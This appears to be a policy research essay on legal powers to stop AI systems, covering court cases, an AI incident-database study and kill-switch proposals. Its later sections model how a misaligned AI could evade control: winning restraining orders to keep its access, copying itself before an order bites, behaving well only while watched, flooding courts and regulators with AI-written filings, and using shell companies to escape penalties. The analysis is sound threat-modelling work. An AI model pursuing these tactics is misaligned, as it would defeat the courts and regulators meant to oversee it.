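In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes its users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from and that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen coins. Part of the service consisted of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could alter or switch off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to block these programs, because nobody could own or control them and so they were not property.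 The programs kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury dropped in March 2025.

Sanctions could still be of some use against an AI with no known operator. The Treasury could list the wallets that held the AI's money, and exchanges would refuse to deal with them. But the appeals court read a 1977 statute as written, much as the Ninth Circuit did with the hacking law in Perplexity's case, and left it to Congress to cover technology that nobody controls.

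### When a judge blocks the government

#### The drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and reasoned that the department had assumed, without showing why, that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

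The injunction hardly helped the drillers, because the department withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second with much the same effect on July 12. The judge treated this as contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. The appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction covered only the first moratorium and did not forbid another. Apple has since made a similar argument about the difference between an order's wording and its purpose. In this case, the difference let the government restore a stop that a court had cancelled.

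The department lifted the second moratorium in October, but its effects lasted longer. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A study that Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, though it is hard to separate the moratorium's effects from those of the spill.

An order to halt all advanced AI after one company's model misbehaved would invite the same objection as the first moratorium. The government could answer that objection better if it acted against a single model. Copies of a model have identical parameters, unlike drilling rigs, which may differ in age, equipment and crew, so a dangerous tendency in one copy is a good reason to suspect the others.

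#### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had already fought the government in court that year. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government had intended that label for suppliers an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

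Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. The government argued that it could choose its suppliers, that refusing a contract term was a business decision and not protected speech, and that a company with objections to military uses might disable or alter its model during an operation. The last argument has some basis, because a developer that can update a model can also change how it behaves, and the department might not notice in time.

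Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after the complaint. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that the government had probably denied the company a fair chance to respond and misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. Her order still let the department buy AI from other companies. She suspended the order for a week so that the government could appeal, which it did.

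Anthropic won protection from one version of the label within weeks. But the department had also relied on a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge the label under that statute in an appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the second version while the case continued, so that version stayed in force. The judges accepted that Anthropic was probably suffering irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, in May.

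Wilf-Townsend calls the government's action overbroad and retaliatory, and cites the first ruling as an example of a court acting quickly. The two rulings together give a less clear picture, because judges in the same dispute disagreed, mainly over how far to defer to the government on security.

#### xAI's late request

Companies can also lose because they ask for protection at the last moment. On July 29, 2026, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO) against a Minnesota law due to take effect three days later, and didn't get one. A judge with three days to rule has little time to study a new statute, and a company that had known the starting date for longer may struggle to blame the emergency on the state. However, TikTok had won its order against a download ban within four days, so a short deadline doesn't always defeat a company. Failing to get a TRO doesn't settle whether the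 law is valid, but the company normally has to obey the law until a court decides.

### What review protects, and what it could cost

Without judicial review, a government could shut down a company for criticizing it, and Lin found that something close to this had probably happened. Review also guards against honest mistakes. Fable's shutdown reportedly affected hundreds of millions of people, none of whom could read the evidence for it. A dangerous AI could also exploit an agency that acted on a few phone calls, by sending officials a convincing report about a competitor's model or about the one model good at detecting it.

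The same protection would help a dangerous AI that operated behind a company. The company's lawyers would point to satisfied customers, outside experts who thought the order excessive, and officials who wouldn't explain themselves, all of which Anthropic could point to in June. This evidence would look much the same whether the model was harmless or only behaved well while people watched it. Public insults from officials would further help the company's case, because the judge might conclude that the officials were taking revenge.

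Suppose that p is the probability that the AI is dangerous, C is the cost of letting a dangerous AI resume, and H is the cost of keeping a harmless one switched off. On expected cost alone, a judge should keep the stop in place when

pC > (1 − p)H.

If H is $1 billion and p is 1%, the judge should keep the AI switched off whenever releasing a dangerous one would cost more than $99 billion. A serious attempt by an AI to seize power would easily cost more than that. But almost any order would pass this test if officials only had to name a large enough disaster. The New Orleans judge was in effect asking for evidence about p, and a court that stopped asking for it could not tell a justified order from an abusive one.

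The effect of a review depends heavily on whether the order stays in force while the judge decides. If it does, a review like Lin's holds up a harmless company for 17 days but doesn't help a dangerous AI. If the judge suspends the order first, the AI may need only minutes to copy itself to a machine that no later order can reach. The Interior Department was able to restore its moratorium after 20 days because the oil rigs were still under its authority, but a second order against an AI might come too late.

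Judges have some room to limit this risk. They can read classified evidence in private, so the government can explain its order without publicly revealing a weakness. A judge could also restore customers' access while forbidding the company to move or copy the model. That would remove much of the commercial harm, but it would work only if someone could check that no copy had left.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

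Famous cases don't show how often governments or courts step in, so Perez tried to measure this using the 1,480 reported harms and near misses in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database. Perez used 80 reports to develop the questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex answer them for the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether someone could have stopped it. They agreed on the first question in 91% of incidents, on the second in 80% and on the third in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, particularly because "no stop" was such a common answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, which is moderate at best. Perez settled the remaining disagreements using rules set beforehand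 and personal judgment. Perez also checked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and found that five needed changing.

AI was incidental in 187 incidents. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own developer or operator | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency's order | 58 | 4.8% |
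| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical safeguard in the system | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

Disputes over coding don't change the 80% figure much. It rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way, and it is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But the database collects things that went wrong, so it may miss cases where a company quietly stopped a system before it did any harm. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. When a shopping mall withdrew its security robots a few days after one ran into a child, Perez didn't count it because the harm was already over. Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after a fatal crash.

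Agencies stopped more systems than courts did, but Perez didn't measure how long each stop took, so the table doesn't show that agencies were faster. The agency figure includes the 737 MAX, and the court figure includes a Brazilian order against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional rights, and only 13 on private claims, such as negligence or breach of contract, which are the kind an ordinary victim would bring.

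Perez also asked what was missing when nobody stopped a system. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary legal authority was missing in 506 and the necessary technology in 126. This result depends heavily on a coding rule that treated AI-generated fakes spread on platforms as a legal problem, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them.

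The result was reversed for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Technology was the missing part in 30 incidents and legal authority in only 5. The numbers are small, and many of the systems were vehicles and robots, but these incidents are the closest the study comes to a misaligned AI. They suggest that new powers for agencies and courts would not be enough unless someone also built the technology to carry out their orders. Perez found only two incidents in which a system appeared to resist being stopped, and neither resembles an AI planning to escape. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political theme despite attempts to correct it.

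### The powers that exist and the powers proposed

Perez then looked for binding rules on stopping AI in forty laws, standards and company policies, and found them in seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI-generated content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The California law is the closest the United States has to such a provision, but it only requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if that customer has removed the system's ability to label its output. Other customers can keep using the system.

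The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives it to the business using the system, and no public authority can press it. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Korea's rule, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But nobody is assigned to make that request, and Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency.

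Stopping an AI agent may require action in several places. Someone can cut off the model, the agent's access to other services, the servers that run the model or the agent, the chips or the electricity. Different companies often control these, and an agent cut off at one point may continue at another. No rule in force covers the servers, the chips or the electricity.

Perez therefore proposes an emergency power over infrastructure. The responsible agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency justified it again, and affected companies could get prompt review. The businesses would have to agree on a plan for stopping the system before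 anyone deployed it.

This would let the agency act without knowing who operated the AI, a problem that defeats many lawsuits, but the agency would still have to find the machines. The requirement of imminent harm might also exclude an AI that gathered money and computing power gradually, without any single act that looked like an emergency. If the order expired while the agency was still looking for evidence, the AI could resume. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization, so that delay would hinder the AI instead of the agency. Perez notes that this only helps if whoever grants the renewals has good evidence.

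The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government part of this power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Representative Moran as the only cosponsor. Developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take such measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records.

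The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would get an answer within five days. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a dangerous system would stay off while the Secretary decided. The House sent the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not passed it by early October, when Perez last revised the study.

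The bill has two important gaps: the Secretary can act only after an incident, and can send orders only to the company that operates the AI, not to its suppliers. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so under this bill the Secretary would have had no one to send an order to until then.

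## What an AI could gain by going to court itself

Kolt calls AI agents that ask courts for help "consumers of law." A misaligned AI might want a judgment that brings in money, a temporary order that protects its access to something it needs, or a delay before someone else's order takes effect. It could get the temporary order or the delay even in a case it was certain to lose.

### Who could sue for an AI

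An AI can't sue in its own name. Kolt notes that AI agents lack both legal personhood and standing, the right to bring a particular case. In a US federal court, a claimant has standing only if the defendant caused it a concrete injury that the court can remedy, so an AI would need a company or person with such an injury to sue for it. Kolt mentions websites, such as Rent-A-Human, where AI agents can already hire people to act for them. A hired stranger would have no injury of their own, but someone who is owed money can usually sell the claim, and the buyer can then sue.

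A company also needs a licensed lawyer in federal court and in most state courts, except for some small claims. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, uses this kind of rule against Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that courts would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. He asks what good such a lawyer would be when a human one still has to file the motion. His point is fair for companies, but individuals may represent themselves and file whatever an AI writes for them.

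A person also has to sign each court paper. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable check, that the paper's factual claims have support and that it isn't meant to harass anyone or cause needless delay. A judge can fine a signer who breaks the rule, though an opponent who wants a fine must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper. Witnesses who lie under oath commit a crime. These penalties would deter many of the humans an AI needed, but not an honest lawyer who believed false records the AI had supplied.

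### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

hiQ, the small San Francisco company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop and cited the anti-hacking law that Amazon later used against Perplexity. hiQ sued first. It told the court that it would go out of business without the data.

On August 14, 2017, about ten weeks after hiQ sued, Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction that required LinkedIn to remove its blocks on public profiles within 24 hours. Chen thought there were serious questions about whether an anti-hacking law could cover pages that anyone can read without a password. Under the Ninth Circuit's relaxed test, that was enough for an injunction because hiQ stood to lose much more than LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider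 in 2021, upheld it again in April 2022.

hiQ lost that November on a different question. Chen ruled that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used false accounts. In December hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000, a permanent ban on collecting the data, and a duty to destroy its software and the profiles it had copied.

The emergency order had protected hiQ's access for about five years. Spread over that time, $500,000 comes to roughly $8,000 a month, although hiQ's legal bills must have been far higher. hiQ did not benefit for the full five years, because it had largely stopped operating before it lost. Customers may have been unwilling to rely on a supplier that could lose its data in the next ruling.

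An AI might make better use of the time. It could learn from the data, or sell what it had learned, years before anyone ordered it to delete the copies. It might also need much less than five years. If a cloud provider were about to close its account, a two-week temporary restraining order would give it ample time to move elsewhere.

But judges don't always protect access. Parler asked a court to restore its web hosting in 2021 and lost within ten days. An AI that needed rented servers would be closer to Parler's position than to hiQ's, because Parler wanted Amazon to take it back as a customer, while hiQ only wanted LinkedIn to leave public pages open to it.

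### Lawsuits written with AI

Winning an order like hiQ's takes skill and luck, but an AI could also file a great many ordinary claims. The best evidence about this comes from people who sue without a lawyer, called *pro se* litigants in American law. Chatbots have made it much easier for them to write a complaint.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation, and matched the cases to 46 million docket entries. Most of the increase it found in litigants without lawyers came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

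| Self-represented cases in federal court | Before AI | 2025 or after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civil filings | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Share dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Share settled | About 20% | 23% |

The last two rows include only cases that ended within 180 days. Self-represented litigants won fewer than 1% of those cases both before and after. Filings still seem to be growing. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May, more than in all of 2023.

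Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and contains too few by self-represented people, who may use AI more.

#### Whether AI caused the increase

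Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Their evidence is that the self-represented share had been steady for almost two decades, then rose sharply in simple cases such as consumer credit and civil rights but barely moved in specialized ones such as patents. In all but six states, the number of filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total before AI.

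Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in filings. The rise had already started in 2021, when household debt was growing. In 2025 federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply, which may have left people to sue for themselves. The response also questions the detector's accuracy, because such tools can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for a chatbot's.

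The single flag among 800 older complaints suggests that false alarms are rare, at least in this sample. The economic explanation is harder to dismiss, because self-represented filings also rose around the last financial crisis. The increase was nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013 according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, or 42% from 2008 to 2012 according to the Georgetown response. But the 2025 figure is 79% above the earlier average, so AI is probably the main cause, though nobody knows how many of these people would have sued without it.

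#### Whether AI helps people win

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar increase, from 11.33% to 16.94%, across about 2.8 million filings. Both studies use the same federal records, so they aren't independent evidence of the rise. Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 complaints in civil rights cases and cases under various other statutes, and flagged likely AI writing by a combination of similar sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse, and an unusually varied vocabulary.

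The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. More of them also ended before the defendant answered, and more came from first-time claimants. These results cover only finished cases, so they leave out slower ones that the claimant may still win.

Cohen-Sasson told Law360 that the effort of writing a complaint used to deter people with weak claims, and that a lawyer might have warned them, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. If so, the AI complaints fail because people choose weak claims, and a capable AI that chose its own might do much better. Law360 also interviewed Nan Zhong, a software manager who used AI to write discrimination suits against four universities after he couldn't find a lawyer. He has partly defeated one attempt to dismiss them.

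State courts hear most American lawsuits and usually charge less than federal courts. A Stanford study found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, other than debt collection cases, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

### Winning when nobody answers

A weak claim can still succeed if the defendant never responds, and American debt collectors have relied on this for years. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that debt-collection suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of the defendants lose by default, even though many of the claims have no merit.

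A collection company typically buys thousands of unpaid debts at a discount, and software fills in a complaint for each. Someone delivers the papers, and the defendant usually has a few weeks to answer. If the defendant doesn't answer, the company asks for a default judgment. If the claim is for a fixed sum, a court clerk can often enter the judgment without a judge reading the file. The company can then take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

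Suppose an AI's company files 10,000 claims for $2,000 each. Shah and Levy put the federal filing fee at $405, about double the median fee in state courts, so filing in state courts might cost $2 million. If 70% of the defendants don't respond, the company wins judgments worth $14 million. It has to collect a seventh of that to cover the fees, and more to pay for lawyers and for buying the debts. An AI willing to invent debts wouldn't have to buy them, but some defendants would complain, and a pattern of false claims could lead investigators to the company.

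The need for a licensed lawyer may not slow an AI's filings much. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that one lawyer at a Georgia firm had signed more than 130,000 debt suits in two years. That is about 250 each working day, or less than two minutes per suit. The firm later settled.

AI could also help the people being sued, but the law may prevent it. Most states forbid anyone without a licence to give legal advice on a particular case. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a form to answer debt claims. A federal judge protected the program with an injunction, but an appeals court later cancelled the injunction because he had applied the wrong free speech test. Curl and colleagues think an AI tool for the same purpose would face similar uncertainty, while nothing comparable stops a debt collector's lawyers from using AI.

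An AI could win cash through default judgments, but probably not the assets that would make it powerful, because the owners of those assets would respond to the lawsuit. The owner of a data centre would answer a claim to the building, and a bank or chip supplier would answer a claim against it.

### Fees, penalties and filing bans

The $405 fee for starting a federal suit may deter a person with a doubtful grievance. It would matter less to a well-funded AI, which could start 1,000 suits for $405,000. A motion in an existing case usually costs nothing extra. People who can't afford the fee can ask for a waiver, but Cohen-Sasson notes that they must declare their poverty under penalty of perjury.

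The case of Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man, shows how quickly a court's paperwork can grow. A judge dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* reports that he returned three months later with a typed complaint and 50 more filings, written with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. Court staff had to read and record each one. The judge dismissed the case and ordered that any further filings be shredded.

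Courts more often use a pre-filing order, which requires a named litigant to get a judge's permission before starting another case. Because people have a right to go to court, US judges normally have to give the litigant a chance to object, identify the earlier filings that were abusive, and keep the restriction narrow. English judges can make similar civil restraint orders. Both kinds of order depend on a record of abuse by a particular litigant, so an AI could avoid them for a while by using a new company or a different person for each suit.

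Judges can also punish false or abusive filings. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, lawyers said that answering floods of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and the courts often ordered the people who filed the motions to pay. An AI could escape such an order by suing through a company with no money. Some courts could prevent this by requiring the company to deposit security for the other side's costs, if the judge noticed early that it had no money.

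Until then, an AI could gain from the threat of legal bills alone. Curl and colleagues cite the standard principle in litigation economics that the side with higher costs tends to accept a worse settlement. A business facing a $20,000 bill to defeat a baseless claim might pay $5,000 to end it. An AI that can draft motions for almost nothing could repeat this against many businesses, as long as few of them insisted on fighting.

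### How a queue grows

The effect of extra filings depends on how busy the court already is. Suppose a judge can decide 100 motions a month, new ones arrive at random, and the judge takes them in order. In the simplest mathematical queue, where the time needed for each decision also varies at random, the average time from filing to decision is

1/(100 − arrivals) months.

The average wait is 1.5 days with 80 motions a month, 6 days with 95, and 30 days with 99. The 19 extra motions, fewer than Sauve alone filed, make the average wait 20 times as long.

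Courts don't take everything in order, since a judge who receives an emergency application will usually put other work aside. Suppose ten of the motions each month are emergencies and the judge always handles them first:

| Motions per month | Everything in order | Emergency motions | Other motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 8 hours | 1.7 days |
| 95 | 6 days | 8 hours | 6.7 days |
| 99 | 30 days | 8 hours | 33 days |

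Priority protects a victim who needs a TRO if the judge can recognize the emergency. If an AI labelled another 80 motions a month as urgent, the genuine emergencies would take an average of three days. A clerk could remove the obviously false motions, but plausible ones take longer to read. People whose cases are important but not urgent, such as a former customer trying to recover money from the AI's company, wait slightly longer than they would without priority.

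If more motions arrive than a judge can decide, the backlog keeps growing. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. For a judge who can decide 100 motions a month, a doubling from 80 to 160 would add 60 to the backlog every month, and after a year a new motion would wait more than seven months. Arbel also calculated that moving all US funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30% at most. A 30% increase would cut the wait after a year to a little under three months, but the wait would still be growing.

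Federal courts haven't slowed down like this yet. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more early docket entries per court than before AI, but the share of those cases finished within 180 days had hardly changed. Many docket entries need no decision, and judges may have had spare time or may be spending less time on each filing. Under the formula, waits can stay short for a long time and then rise suddenly. Shah told the Washington Post, as Futurism reported, that courts unable to manage the surge would "basically have to grind to a halt".

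An AI could choose to file in a small court. Self-represented filings in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Immigrants had heard that the court was fast and wanted it to order a government agency to act on their applications. A court's reputation for speed can attract enough cases to slow it down, even when the people filing aren't trying to overwhelm it.

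### When delay is the aim

Curl and colleagues argue that even very capable AI won't automatically make it cheaper for people to get what they want from the law. They point to three bottlenecks. Regulation limits who may give legal advice and who may invest in law firms. In a lawsuit, both sides can use AI, so each may have to do more work for the same result. And human judges still need time to decide cases.

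Curl and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the change from paper to electronic documents. Better search tools could have made it cheaper to exchange evidence, but lawyers also demanded and produced more of it. One trade association estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page used at trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the data are too thin to show how digitization itself affected costs.

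This argument is strong for an AI that wants to win. If its opponent uses a similar system, the advantage of better drafting may cancel out, and the judge reads no faster. These limits also reduce the harm an AI could do by suing for assets it has no right to.

An AI that wants delay, however, gains time when its opponent answers a long motion with a long reply, even if the reply is better, because the judge then has two documents to read. Shah and Levy found that docket entries also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23% per case. Such an AI would be relying on the limited speed of human judges. Of the three bottlenecks, only regulation would still hinder it much, because humans must sign its papers and can lose their licences or go to jail.

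Government agencies may be especially easy to delay. Shah and Levy warn that someone suing an agency with AI-written filings can add to its work at little cost, while the agency's costs stay the same. An AI's company could file dozens of suits and record requests against the regulator investigating it. The regulator would have to answer them with the same staff it needed for the investigation.

As in ordinary lawsuits, delay helps an AI only if it already has what it wants. If a judge first issues a temporary restraining order against it or freezes its money, every extra motion keeps those restrictions in place longer. A judge who suspects stalling can also refuse extensions, limit the length of filings, and in extreme cases enter judgment against the party responsible. Delay would therefore work best in the weeks before the first order. A cloud provider that can close an account under its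 own contract can do so without a court order, unless the AI persuades a judge to stop it, as hiQ did with LinkedIn.

An AI might also slow a court without being a party to any case. It could offer a free legal chatbot that told thousands of users their weak claims were strong and helped them file. The users would have real grievances and sign their own papers, so the court would direct any fines and filing bans at them. Nobody has reported an AI doing this deliberately, and the extra cases would delay everyone in that court, including the AI's own company if it needed a ruling.

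Courts could respond by using AI themselves, since faster decisions would make flooding less effective. Shah and Levy say that current guidance forbids federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, although Kolt notes that some judges have openly used it for research and drafting. Kolt also expects most legal agents to rely on the same few underlying models, which would share the same biases. If an AI knew which model a court used, it could test thousands of versions of an argument on its own copy of that model and file the one that worked best.
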